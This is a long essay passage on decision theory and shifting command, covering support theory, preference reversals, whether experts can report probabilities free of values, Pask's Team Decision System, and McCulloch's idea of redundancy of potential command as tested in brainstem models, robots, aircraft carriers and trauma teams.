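Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) generalises the result. In this theory people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of one event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

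P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking a description, which means listing some of the cases it covers, generally increases its support. Suppose the clinic's doctor has a support of 3 for "infection" and 12 for "no infection". The judged probability of infection is 3/15, or 0.20, which is above the threshold of 0.18, so the doctor treats. Now suppose the software replaces "no infection" with "an allergy, a reaction to a medicine, exhaustion or some other harmless cause", and the longer description has a support of 17. The judged probability drops to 3/20, or 0.15, and the doctor sends the patient home. Nobody has learned anything about the patient. (The effect is weaker when people judge frequencies than when they judge probabilities, but the car question already asked for frequencies.)

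Listing every cause people can think of does not fully solve the problem, because a vivid description can also push an estimate too high. Slovic and colleagues cite the early debate over recombinant DNA. Scientists raised the remote possibility that newly created organisms might escape from laboratories, and discussing it made the danger seem greater, whatever the evidence. Even the full car tree is only a more complete model, and its proportions are people's estimates, not repair records.

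Omissions also occur when the stakes are much higher than a delayed trip. In *Decision theory as an aid to private choice*, Brown (2012) draws on some fifty years of applying decision theory to real problems and recalls a safety rule that required an estimate of the probability that people would break into a nuclear waste site within 10,000 years. A risk analyst argued for one in a million, which was the probability of disruptive mining, the only kind of intrusion he could think of that had a validated probability. He had in effect assigned zero probability to the branch for "all other problems".

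### The method of asking

Valuations can shift as well. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic's 1971 paper *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* compared two ways of finding out which of two bets a person prefers. One bet in each pair offered a high chance of a modest prize, and the other a low chance of a large prize. Participants chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A person who prefers one bet should ask at least as much for it as for the other. Yet 127 of the 173 participants in the first experiment set a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

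The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected a flaw in the experiments. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) they listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and participants' distrust of psychologists, and designed their own version to rule most of them out. In one of their pairs, the safer bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1. The long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average the bets were worth almost the same, $3.86 and $3.85. When participants who played for real money chose the safer bet, they still put a higher price on the long shot about 70 per cent of the time. For participants paid a flat fee, the figure was 56 per cent. The opposite reversal was much rarer, at 13 and 11 per cent, so careless answering cannot account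 for the pattern.

Critics then questioned the payment method. Charles Holt in 1986, and Edi Karni and Zvi Safra in 1987, showed that the usual ways of rewarding honest prices work only if people obey the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A person with orderly preferences who violated that axiom could appear to reverse them. Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman answered in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990) with a payment scheme that used prices only to rank the bets, and the reversals remained. They also added comparisons with a fixed sum of cash, which let them trace the cause. About a tenth of the reversals came from circular preferences, and about two thirds came from people asking too much for the long shot. Because a price is a sum of money, people who have to name one seem to give extra weight to the size of the prize.

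Experience can remove preference reversals, at least in a market where they lose people money, but a patient choosing a treatment gets no comparable practice. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu (1990) traded with participants who preferred a safer bet but put a higher price on a long shot. The experimenters sold each participant the long shot at the participant's price, swapped it for the safer bet, and bought that back at the participant's lower price. The participants ended up with no bet and less money, and after about three such rounds the reversals had disappeared.

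In these reversals, the method of asking seems to help create the value, unlike in the case of Mr Smith's state-dependent utilities, where the values were stable but hard to observe. A ten-point change in one value was enough to reverse the clinic's recommendation, and switching from a rating scale to a question about money could easily shift an answer by that much. The clerk who designed the questionnaire would then have helped determine how the outcome was valued without expressing any view about health.

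Beliefs are open to the same influence. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment by Fischhoff and Donald MacGregor in which four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were, each answering a different form of the same question. For diabetes, people who estimated the deaths per 100,000 patients gave an average of 487. Those who were told how many people had diabetes and estimated how many of them died gave the equivalent of 101. Those who estimated how many patients survived for each one who died gave the equivalent of 52, and those who were told the number of deaths and estimated the number of survivors gave the equivalent of 5,666. The true figure was 800. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest.

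### Can an expert supply only a probability?

Having experts report the facts while somebody else supplies the values is attractive for political as well as technical reasons. Philosophers of science were arguing about whether this is possible well before psychologists ran these experiments.

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments simply by doing science. Their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is a matter of value. We would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

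In the clinic example, if accepting that the patient is ill means treating them, then acceptance requires a probability of at least 0.18 with the original values, and at least 0.10 with those of the patient who dreads a week of worry. A laboratory that reports only "infected" or "not infected" must use such a cut-off, so it has used somebody's values.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Different people will act on the same hypothesis for different purposes. Whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus matters more if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know where it will go. No single cut-off could be right for both uses. The scientist should report a probability, and whoever has to act can combine it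 with the relevant utilities. The clinic works the same way, since its machine reports 0.15 and others set the threshold.

Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that to report a probability of 0.15, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that a person can be confident to degree 0.15 that the patient is ill without first accepting a theory about their own confidence, just as a person can be cold without accepting the hypothesis "I am cold". Jeffrey seems to be right on that narrow point.

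But when a probability comes from an instrument, a panel or a long study, people have already accepted some claims in producing it. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) discusses an experiment that exposed rats to dioxins. Pathologists counted the tumours on slides of the rats' livers, and other pathologists who later re-examined the slides got different counts. Some of the slides were borderline. A pathologist who counts these as tumours risks making a safe dose look dangerous, and one who doesn't risks the opposite. Any probability of cancer later computed from the counts depends on these judgments.

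The pathologists could describe each borderline slide, and an analyst could compute the risk under both readings. This preserves Jeffrey's division of labour as long as someone later in the process has the time and knowledge to use the extra detail. The division is harder to maintain when the judgment is about what to look for, as with the nuclear waste site, because an analyst cannot report a range over scenarios that never occurred to him. Jeffrey's proposal works best for a well-understood quantity inside an agreed model, but the people who agree on the model then make some of the value judgments that he wanted to leave to the user.

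### The Richmond conferences

Decision analysts faced a practical version of this dispute in the late 1970s. Over five years, the US Army Research Institute for the Behavioral and Social Sciences sponsored four conferences on "Decision Making in Complex Systems" in Richmond, on the edge of London, each with eight to twelve contributing participants. The organiser was Gordon Pask, a British cyberneticist who ran a laboratory there and travelled around Europe interviewing candidates.

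Pask (1982), in *Knowledge and Innovation of Decision Makers*, gives his own history of the meetings. The early ones were mostly mainstream, and Kahneman and Tversky gave papers at the first. But the participants felt that decision theory dealt poorly with long sequences of choices, simultaneous activities, and people who change their view of a problem while working on it. Pask invited more heterodox speakers to the later meetings. Ron Atkin, a mathematician, doubted that one can represent most social events as points on a timeline, each with a probability. The Norwegian Stein Bråten treated the interaction between people, rather than the individual's choice, as the basic unit of a decision.

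Much of the discussion at the second conference was about what decision analysis is for, and Pask found that its users gave quite different answers. At one extreme, it is a conversation in which the analyst and the client debate the client's problem, formulate it in several ways that may conflict, and try to resolve the conflicts. They may never reach a table of probabilities and utilities, but the client still benefits from seeing the situation more coherently. At the other extreme, the conversation is only a way to fill in a model in orderly stages. The analyst elicits the structure, determines the possible outcomes, chooses the attributes that matter, gets the client to rate them, and collects the probabilities.

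The staged reading assumes that each part will stay settled while the analyst works on the next. On the conversational reading, a client's trouble valuing an outcome may mean that the outcome is badly described, and the analyst and client go back and change the model. Pask thought the staged reading was rarely tenable in complex command and control. He was not neutral, since he had a rival theory and a machine to go with it, and he reported the participants' views without testing one reading against the other. The experiments on fault trees and prices are evidence against working through the stages without revisiting earlier ones. If people overlook what a model omits, the probabilities an analyst collects at the end will reflect those omissions.

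### Pask's Team Decision System

Pask's machine, the Team Decision System, simulated a mission that lasted about four hours. The commanders protected trade between four bases in a "space" of 64 by 64 cells that joined up at the edges like an inner tube. Barges carried energy between the bases, and intruders destroyed the barges, so the bases would run down if the commanders did nothing. Each commander controlled two to four ships, which could destroy intruders with mines. Using too many mines in one area tore a hole or crack in space, which only two ships working together could repair. A display showed the cells around each ship without using energy, but a wider view used some.

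No commander could steer every ship at every moment, so commanders relied on tactics, which were strings of conditional instructions. For example, a ship might move north unless its energy fell below a set level, then go to a certain place and mine any intruder within a given distance if it had enough energy left, and otherwise refuel at Base B. The system stored each tactic under a label, and later tactics could call on it. A ship could also request that a second ship carry out one of the second ship's own tactics. Whether the second ship did so depended on what it was doing at the time, so a commander's own ships could come into conflict.

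Pask also ruled out inaction by having every ship run some tactic at all times. A new ship with no instructions followed a built-in tactic of moving around in a small region, which used up energy to no purpose. A commander who gave no order had therefore not avoided a choice, because the ship carried on with whatever tactic applied by default.

A stored tactic combines the parts that decision analysis tries to separate. Suppose a ship turns back when its energy falls below 20 units. The commander who set that number may have thought the base was far away, or may have been unwilling to risk the ship. Anyone who reads the tactic later sees only the 20 and cannot tell why he chose it, as with the cut-off in the hospital's protocol. If the commander learns that the base is closer than he thought, the ship will still turn back below 20 units, because his belief about the distance is not stored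 separately.

Pask made further delegation possible by connecting the simulation to THOUGHTSTICKER, a program that recorded the commanders' tactics as a network of related topics. In an emergency, the program could offer commanders a short list of tactics from past experience. If there was no time for a person to decide, it could control the ships itself. In the version Pask was planning, ships would collect information that their commander might not have and write programs for one another. "Action may occur without the commander's direct sanction", he wrote. He hoped this would put into practice Warren McCulloch's idea that command can pass to whichever component has the needed information.

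There is little evidence of how well any of this worked. Pask states that his 1982 report contains no data apart from informal observations, and he refers readers to earlier reports to the Army for the rest. He observed that many commanders lost track of where their ships were. Of eight who sketched the routes their ships had taken, seven got them grossly wrong, even after several missions. Adding landmarks to the display seemed to help, though Pask judged this largely by eye and had not finished the experiment. He also called the system far too inflexible, since even small changes meant rewriting the programs. The project shows that people can run a mission through stored conditional orders, but Pask reports no comparison with conventional decision analysis, so we can't tell whether they do better this way.

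### Deciding how to decide

If the model shapes everything that follows, it should be chosen with some care. But that choice is also a decision, with its own options, uncertainties and values, and making it well seems to require another model.

In *Decision*, a draft for the third Richmond conference, Gaines (1978) finds this regress in every science. A scientist decides which domain to study, how to observe it, what counts as an explanation, which explanation fits best and whether to collect more data. These decisions lie outside the science they produce and belong to a further study, which rests on decisions of its own, "and so on ad infinitum". Gaines concludes that a unified model of decision is strictly impossible, because anyone who studies decisions is already making them.

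Gaines describes three attitudes to the problem and finds something useful in each. Sceptics hold that decisions have no foundation, which helps people abandon a rule that works but not as well as it could. Others believe in one correct foundation, which keeps them looking for it. They risk assuming more than they realise, which Gaines illustrates with a proof that the largest positive integer is 1. Suppose there is a largest positive integer. Its square cannot be larger, so it must equal its own square, and the only positive integer that does is 1. Every step is sound except the assumption that there is such a number. An analyst who sets out to find "the best model" can make the same mistake, since there may be several models, none better than the others. The third attitude is pluralism, which Gaines thinks describes everyday practice best. People usually have several sufficient grounds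 for a decision, just as they have several cues to an object's distance, and the hard part is settling conflicts between those grounds.

The economist Barton Lipman formalized the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (1991). His agent doesn't know which action is best because she has not worked out all the consequences of what she knows. She can choose a method of calculation, but she doesn't know which method is best either, or how best to choose a method, and so on. Lipman shows that under certain conditions the levels converge. There is then a choice problem large enough to include the choices at every level, and adding another level changes nothing. This lets a theorist describe a person with limited reasoning ability as choosing sensibly. It is less useful to the agent, who would need to do a lot of reasoning to find the point of convergence.

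In practice the regress need not cost much. Brown cites a rule of thumb, attributed to Ronald Howard, that it is worth spending about 1 per cent of what is at stake on improving a decision. For a choice worth $100,000, that is $1,000. Brown adds that it would make no sense to spend another $1,000 on deciding how to spend the first. If the same rule applied at every level, the next would get $10 and the one after that 10 cents, and the infinite series would total about $1,010. The budget for the upper levels soon becomes so small that people have to settle them by habit or intuition.

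Being unable to keep the parts apart is often harmless, because a choice between models matters only if they recommend different options. The manufacturer that Phillips advised, for example, could leave its disputed figures unsettled. The difficulty remains with models that nobody has thought of, because they are never compared.

### When is a model good enough?

Lawrence Phillips, who advised that manufacturer, gave decision analysts' most developed answer in a 1984 paper, *A Theory of Requisite Decision Models*. He calls a model requisite when its form and content are sufficient to solve the problem. The people who own the problem build the model with a specialist, starting with a simple version and comparing its results with their intuitions. If the difference makes them uneasy, either the model has left something out or the intuition was wrong, so they change one or the other and compare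 again. The model is requisite when no new insights appear.

This defence accepts most of what the critics say. A requisite model is not meant to represent the world or anyone's pre-existing preferences accurately. Its makers expect the values to change as they work, and they revisit the structure whenever a number looks strange. In Pask's terms, this is the conversational reading of decision analysis with the mathematics kept.

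The method's weak point is its stopping rule, because people may feel no unease about a model that leaves out a lot. In the car experiment, removing large sections of the tree had little effect on how complete people thought it was. A group could therefore revise a pruned tree, find nothing new to say and declare it requisite. In Phillips's case, the managing director noticed that the tree had no branch for a troubled launch, but the method could not guarantee that anyone would. It seems safer to ask a few people to list the possible causes before they see anyone's model, and to compare the lists afterwards.

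Brown's remedy is to make a judgment in several ways, one of them intuition, and then reconcile the results, though he admits that the art of reconciling them is undeveloped. He spent his career on formal models, but he thinks they rarely bring people closer to the choice that would make the best use of everything they know, except at prohibitive cost. He quotes Kahneman, who tried to introduce decision analysis (DA) at Israel's foreign ministry in the 1970s and called the attempt an abject failure. "Relative to what we believed forty years ago, DA has certainly failed", Kahneman told him, though he added that many of its ideas had become part of good practice. Harvard Business School, where much of the early teaching took place, had dropped the subject by the 1990s. Brown knew of published success stories from business, but he had not seen evidence that the analyses changed what anyone did.

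Brown does find formal models useful, especially when a choice depends on a question of degree. At 55 he had to decide whether to have an arthritic hip replaced at once or to wait ten years, as his surgeon advised. He took the facts from the surgeon and supplied the values himself. In his illustrative figures, he valued an operation that had to be repeated at 50, one that did not at 90, and waiting at 60. With a 40 per cent chance of a repeat, operating at once scored 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 90 = 74, and it would have scored higher than waiting unless that chance exceeded 75 per cent. The surgeon accepted the inputs, acknowledged that he had underplayed some considerations, and agreed to operate. Two months later Brown took a high-impact aerobics class, against advice he had fully accepted, and dislodged the new hip. He had been confident that he would avoid jolts. Allowing for that mistake would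 not have changed the choice, but no expert could have supplied the estimate he got wrong, because it was a prediction of his own behaviour.

In this case, as in several of Brown's examples, the preference came before the formal model. His first impulse had been to have the operation. He thinks models are often easier to fit to a decision than to use in making one, and that a model built afterwards can still help check the reasoning and persuade other people. It can also supply a rationale that had little to do with how the decision was made, which makes it harder to identify the decision maker from the analysis.

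The evidence for all this is one consultant's recollections. Brown measures success against an ideal choice that nobody can observe and that he concedes he has trouble defining. A decision theorist had objected to him that people construct their values as they go along and have no inherent values to discover. The preference reversals can naturally be read the same way. Brown replied that the values need only exist at the moment of choice. His reply preserves the idea of an ideal choice, but it lets whoever arranges that moment considerably influence the values.

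One of Brown's first assignments, in 1961, was to advise a vice-president of Stanley Tools on where to put the company's European headquarters. Brown's model used the economic criteria the vice-president had given him, and it favoured southern Germany. The vice-president chose Geneva, which had an international school for his children. Brown later wrote that he had missed the decisive criterion if his client was the vice-president. If his client was the company, which was paying him, the model had included the right criteria and the vice-president had substituted his own.

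## What is redundancy of potential command?

In a system with redundancy of potential command, many components can take command, and at any moment the one with the information needed does so. Warren McCulloch, an American neurophysiologist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), developed the idea from his work on nerve circuits, which had already led him to doubt that an animal's values fit on a single scale. He thought that some systems do better this way than with a permanent decision maker. Brown, by contrast, assumed that his client at Stanley Tools was the same party throughout the work, though he never settled whether that party was the vice-president or the company.

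### A circle of preferences

In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch treated a purposive activity as a closed circuit. For example, when a hungry animal eats, the food changes its body, and nerves signal the change back to the brain. An animal has to choose when it cannot do two such activities together, and McCulloch pictured the choice as one circuit inhibiting the other. If the circuit for eating inhibits the circuit for drinking, an animal that could do either will eat.

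An animal's circuits can form a ranking in which each one inhibits all those below it. When an observer offers the animal two activities at a time, it will always take the higher one, so the observer can give each activity a number for its value. McCulloch showed that one can draw such a net on a sheet of paper without any lines crossing.

He then described a net of six neurons in which A inhibits B, B inhibits C, and C inhibits A. An animal with this net chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utilities can describe these choices, because the first two require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) and the last requires u(C) > u(A). The net's diagram needs one crossing between lines when drawn on paper, but none when drawn on the surface of a ring doughnut.

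McCulloch called this arrangement a heterarchy of values. Arbib points out in *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* that the dictionary meaning of "heterarchy" is rule by an alien, but McCulloch's sense caught on. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on artificial intelligence at MIT, later used the word for control structures in problem-solving programs. It now commonly means an organisation whose components have no single fixed ranking.

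Savage's postulates exclude such circles. McCulloch thought the circle showed consistency of a higher order. The six neurons in the net produce circular choices every time, so such choices need not come from carelessness. But that doesn't make them sensible, because a trader could take money from an agent who makes them, as Chu and Chu did from people whose prices and choices disagreed. McCulloch ran no experiment of his own and relied on reports of circular preference from aesthetics, economics and the study of conditioned reflexes. Some apparent circles may have the same explanation as the diner's switch from salmon to steak.

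The paper considers only pairs of activities. If the animal could do A, B or C, each circuit would be inhibited by one of the others, and that pattern alone would not determine which activity the animal did, if any.

### Command in the brainstem

In the 1950s McCulloch turned to the reticular formation, a network of nerve cells that runs through the core of the brainstem. Scheibel, an anatomist who had worked in McCulloch's laboratory, recalls in *Warren and the Brain Stem Reticular Core* how the idea of shifting command arose. Scheibel's stained sections showed that many of the large cells there have disc-shaped fields of branches, packed along the brainstem like a stack of poker chips. Long fibres connect distant discs, and side branches bring in samples of the signals from nearly every other part of the nervous system. McCulloch concluded that every site in the core could take command,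 and that the first site to receive information urgent to the animal gained control for a time.

Command here means command of the whole body. McCulloch listed about 25 modes of behaviour common to all vertebrates, such as sleeping, fighting, grooming and fleeing, and an animal can be in only one of them at once. In *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates* (1965), McCulloch and Kilmer argued that the reticular formation commits the animal to one of these modes. They wrote that it has "a redundancy of potential command, in which the requisite information constitutes authority".

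Engineers usually use "redundancy" to mean having spare copies of a part, so that the system keeps working when one copy fails. Suppose three identical circuits each give a wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, and the system takes the majority answer. The system will be wrong only when at least two circuits are wrong at the same time, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time. The copies receive the same information and do the same job, so it makes no difference which of them is working. But the sites in McCulloch's account of the brainstem receive different information, and a majority of them may have no information about a danger that one of them has just detected.

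McCulloch worked on both kinds of redundancy and distinguished between them. His *Anastomotic Nets Combating Noise* describes a nervous system so interconnected that every incoming fibre can affect every outgoing one by many paths. He also designed circuits that gave the right output even when their neurons misfired. In his 1959 lecture *Where Is Fancy Bred?*, he listed these reliable circuits among recent achievements. In the same list, he wrote that nobody had yet built redundancy of potential command into a single machine.

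The lecture also describes Pandemonium, a pattern-recognition program by Oliver Selfridge that could read hand-sent Morse code. Its lowest components, called demons, each look for one feature of the signal and "shout" in proportion to how strongly they detect it. Higher demons combine the shouts, and a single component at the top picks the loudest. Information from the lower components determines the answer, but the same component always makes the final selection. McCulloch wanted a system in which no component held that position permanently.

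### The Kilmer, McCulloch and Blum model

The engineer William Kilmer, with McCulloch and J. Blum, published a computer model of the reticular formation in 1969. Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005), in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem?*, rebuilt it from Kilmer's 1997 revision, which is easier to replicate. The figures below are from that revision.

The model has five sensory systems, twelve modules and four modes of behaviour. Each sensory system estimates the probability that the animal should adopt each mode. For each mode, a module receives only one of the five estimates, from a sensory system picked at random. One module might get its estimate for fighting from the eyes and its estimate for fleeing from the ears, while another gets them the other way round.

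At first, each module works alone. It squares its four estimates and divides each square by the sum of the squares, so that the results add up to 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that a module receives 0.9 for fighting, 0.3 for fleeing, 0.6 for feeding and 0.2 for sleeping. The squares are 0.81, 0.09, 0.36 and 0.04, and the module's output is about 0.62, 0.07, 0.28 and 0.03. Without the squaring, fighting's share would be only 0.45.

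The modules then exchange their results. For each mode, a module combines its own sensory estimate X with the figures A and B from two other modules, which are more often near neighbours than distant ones:

q = (X² + Γ(A² + B²)) / (1 + 2Γ)

The model again divides each q by the sum over the four modes. Γ controls how much the other modules count. It starts at 0 and rises by 0.25 at each step until it reaches 2. From then on, a module's own senses have a weight of one fifth and each of the two other modules has a weight of two fifths. The sensory estimates stay fixed, but the model picks new partners for each module at every step.

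The system adopts a mode when at least ten of the twelve modules give that mode a figure above 0.51 and at least ten give each of the other modes a figure below 0.49. No component is the chief, and an outside observer uses the count only to tell that the modules have agreed.

Squaring lets some modules influence the result more than others. An undecided module passes on 0.25 for every mode, which squares to about 0.06. A module that passes on 0.97 for fighting, which squares to 0.94, pulls its partners towards fighting about fifteen times as hard. In an earlier paper on the model, quoted by Scheibel, Kilmer, McCulloch and Blum put the principle as "modules having the most information have the most authority". But the formula gives more weight to any high figure for one mode, which can come from good information or from a broken sensor.

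### A simpler illustration

The shift in command is easier to follow in an example with three modules, though this example doesn't use the published rule. Each module gives a probability that the animal should fight. The system averages these probabilities, weighting each by its distance from 0.5, so a module at 0.5 gets no weight.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 | Plain average | Weighted average |
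|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Second occasion | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

On the first occasion the weights are 0, 0.05 and 0.45, so the weighted average is (0.05 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.05) / 0.50 = 0.10. Module 3 prevails, and the animal does not fight. On the second occasion the weights are 0.48, 0.05 and 0, so the weighted average is about 0.94 and module 1 prevails. The rule and the modules are the same both times, so command moved from module 3 to module 1 only because the information changed.

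Using 0.5 as the neutral point involves a hidden value judgment, as the hospital protocol's cut-off did. It is the right threshold for acting only when the benefit of acting rightly equals the harm of acting wrongly. The clinic's threshold was 0.18, so an estimate of 0.15 there is almost a tie, yet this rule would treat it as strong evidence and give it a weight of 0.35. An animal's modules all serve one body, so the hidden judgment is fairly harmless there. In the clinic, the person who knows most about the infection may not share the patient's feelings about a week of worry, and better information alone doesn't entitle that person to decide.

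### How the model performs

Kilmer claimed that his revised model always settles on a mode within 30 steps. Humphries and colleagues ran it 10,000 times on random inputs, and in 1,501 of the runs it did not.

They then used it to control a small robot, as McCulloch had hoped somebody would. The robot used energy continuously and would run out after 500 seconds without recharging. It could fill a reserve by stopping on black tiles and convert the reserve to energy by stopping on white ones. At each turn the controller chose among wandering, avoiding an obstacle and the two kinds of recharging. If it did not settle on one, the robot rested for a second.

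| Controller (simulated robot) | Average survival in seconds |
|---|---|
| Highest signal always wins | 18,972 |
| Model with new random wiring at each choice | Little more than 500 |
| Best of five versions with fixed random wiring | 2,937 |
| Model with wiring found by a genetic algorithm | 105,023 |
| The same method, with noisier signals | 3,023 |

The randomly wired model did about as well as picking actions at random. Humphries and colleagues concluded that its computations had degraded the information it received. The wiring probably explains much of this. The robot version had four sensory systems, each carrying a real signal for just one action and noise for the rest, so random connections would bring each real signal to only three of the twelve modules on average.

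A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best designs and recombines them with small random changes, soon found wiring that worked far better. The comparison with the simplest controller slightly favours the model, because the researchers optimised its wiring but not the signal formulas both used. In the best designs, more modules received the signals for recharging than those for wandering. So before the robot met any tile, the search had already fixed which kinds of information would most easily prevail. Information still shifted command between actions, but within limits set by the wiring.

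These designs also sometimes failed to reach agreement, and the robot stopped at least once in every run. Stopping did little harm, since a robot that stands still for a second is in no danger.

The model is at best half accepted as an account of the brain. Rats can still groom, feed and escape after their forebrains are surgically disconnected, so something in the brainstem must select between actions. Humphries and colleagues consider the reticular formation a candidate. They think the model's stacked modules with partial inputs represent the anatomy fairly, but not its constant random rewiring. In an intact brain, they think much of the selecting is done by the basal ganglia, a group of forebrain structures that can act as a central switch.

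Siegel (1979), in *Behavioral functions of the reticular formation*, found that most cells in the middle of the region respond to one or more senses, which fits the idea of partial inputs. But he suggested that the firing of most of them mainly reflects the excitation of small groups of muscles, a much simpler function than choosing between fighting and fleeing. Later anatomists distinguished so many specialised groups of cells, with their own connections and chemistry, that some proposed keeping the name "reticular formation" only for what was left. Scheibel thought McCulloch's general picture still held despite these findings, though he was writing in tribute to a mentor.

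### From nerve nets to work groups

McCulloch met Gordon Pask in England in the late 1950s and spent many hours watching Pask's machines, which grew threads of metal crystals that could acquire habits. Pask took up redundancy of potential command and applied it to people well before he built the Team Decision System.

John McEwan, a Scottish programmer who had heard Pask lecture, described one of these experiments in the magazine *Anarchy* in 1963. Pupils sat in separate cubicles and imagined they were air traffic controllers, working out an aircraft's position from unreliable messages. A computer gave each of them a kind of money, which they could spend on control over who communicated with whom and over the partial solutions the machine supplied. The group earned more when its results improved and when its structure became more varied. Dominance therefore moved from one pupil to another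 during the exercise.

Some groups settled into fixed roles and standard procedures once they knew the machine. Their performance levelled off, then dropped sharply when the operator introduced something new, such as false information. Pask told his audience he did not yet have enough data to generalise.

McEwan still generalised from Pask's experiment, comparing a workshop whose members organise themselves with one organised by an outside committee. The workers see at once whether an arrangement is working, while the committee finds out late, from summaries, and so falls back on standard procedures. In a system with redundancy of potential command, he wrote, one can't pick out the critical decision-making element, because it changes with the information in the system. He took this as support for anarchism, but the support is weaker than he suggested, because the machine's designer in Pask's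 experiment had decided what counted as success and who got paid for it.

The Australian psychologist Fred Emery drew a related distinction in workplace design. With redundancy of parts, each worker does one narrow job, the organisation keeps replacements available, and supervisors coordinate the whole. With redundancy of functions, each worker can do several jobs but uses only some of these skills at a time, so the group can rearrange itself when conditions change. Emery's distinction is about what people can do. A nurse who knows how to treat an infection adds to the clinic's redundancy of functions, but she adds to its redundancy of potential command only if the others will act on what she says.

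### McCulloch's fleet

Writers often explain the idea with a story about a naval battle. The physicist and cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster told a version, set at Midway in 1942, that the historical record doesn't support. In his telling, the Japanese put the American flagship out of action almost at once, and from then on whichever captain could best see what to do commanded the whole fleet. In fact, when Japanese aircraft crippled the carrier *Yorktown* on the first afternoon, Admiral Fletcher moved to another ship and soon left the direction of the battle to Admiral Spruance, another senior officer.

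McCulloch's 1959 lecture begins with the Spanish Armada of 1588 and doesn't mention Midway or a lost flagship. He credits the English with being the first to fight in single file, with orders passing back from the ships in front, which sighted the enemy first. He says this remained the standard formation until Jutland, the 1916 battle between the British and German fleets. Since then, he says, every large ship has gathered information with its own instruments and received more from the others. He claims that control of the whole fleet, in exercises and in battle, keeps moving to whichever ship has the information needed to commit the fleet. He sums this up as "knowledge constitutes authority" and distinguishes it from both a rigid chain of command and the decentralised command proposed for armies.

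He gives no example of a battle in which this happened, and his history is rough. Fighting in line became standard English practice only in the middle of the seventeenth century. According to The Strategist's *Beating away from the lee shore of Jutland (part 1)*, it is an oversimplification to say that the Royal Navy moved to looser command after Jutland. The navy did come to understand better that subordinate admirals needed authority to respond individually. But giving authority to particular admirals is a much smaller change than letting control pass to any ship with the right information. The fleet is best read as an analogy, and evidence about whether people share command this way has to come from elsewhere.

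### Carrier decks and trauma teams

Some of that evidence comes from American aircraft carriers, which Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied at sea for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but during flight operations the researchers found people coordinating by talking constantly on several channels at once, while experienced crew members listened for anything unusual. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend operations immediately on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Superiors might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish honest mistakes.

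This is close to McCulloch's principle, because a sailor who sees a loose tool on the deck has information the captain lacks. But the sailor can only stop a landing, not send the aircraft elsewhere or launch another. That limit makes the arrangement much easier to run, since two people who both shout "stop" do not contradict each other.

Katherine Klein and colleagues, in *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), observed and interviewed teams in an American trauma centre, where doctors and nurses who may hardly know one another treat badly injured patients within minutes. The attending surgeon (the most senior), a trauma fellow (a surgeon in advanced training) or a resident (the most junior) could lead a team. The senior doctors repeatedly handed active leadership to a junior one and took it back. They tended to hand it over when the patient was stable and the junior doctor seemed able to cope, and to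 step in when the patient got worse or the junior doctor hesitated.

Klein and colleagues argued that this helped the teams perform reliably while also training their newer members. Leadership often moved several times with one patient, but within a clear hierarchy. The attending surgeon could always take it back from the resident, who had no such power over the surgeon. Command therefore followed the senior doctor's judgment about who should have it, and that judgment depended only partly on who held the relevant information. A resident who alone noticed a second wound would still have had to persuade the surgeon.

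Both studies describe organisations that already worked well. Neither compared similar crews or teams with and without shifting command, so long training and strict routines may explain most of the organisations' success. The studies do show that a formal hierarchy and shifting command can coexist, and in both cases the hierarchy determined when command was allowed to shift.

### Costs of shifting command

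A component can act on information held elsewhere only if it receives that information or can at least identify which component has it. Humphries and colleagues calculate that n components need n(n − 1) links if each must directly inhibit every other, but only 2n if a central selector has a link to and from each component. For twelve components, that is 132 links compared with 24. The reticular model avoids the steepest growth by connecting each module to only a few others at a time, but the modules then need several rounds of exchange to agree. For the same reason, McCulloch's ships needed a great deal of radio and radar, and the carrier's crew needed a great deal of talk.

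Two components may also each have information that seems decisive. In the three-module illustration, suppose one module gives fighting 0.95, another gives it 0.05 and the last gives it 0.50. The first two have equal weights and cancel out, leaving an average of exactly 0.50, so the system is deadlocked even though two of its modules gave near-certain values. The robot could rest for a second when this happened, but a trauma team cannot, and an animal facing a predator would probably do better to take either of two escape routes than to stand between them.

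The other possibility is that both components act. Conflicting orders can be worse than either order alone, as in the collision over Überlingen in 2002, when an air traffic controller and an onboard warning system gave one crew opposite instructions. A rule that information confers authority doesn't prevent this, because each component may be right about its own information but lack the other's.

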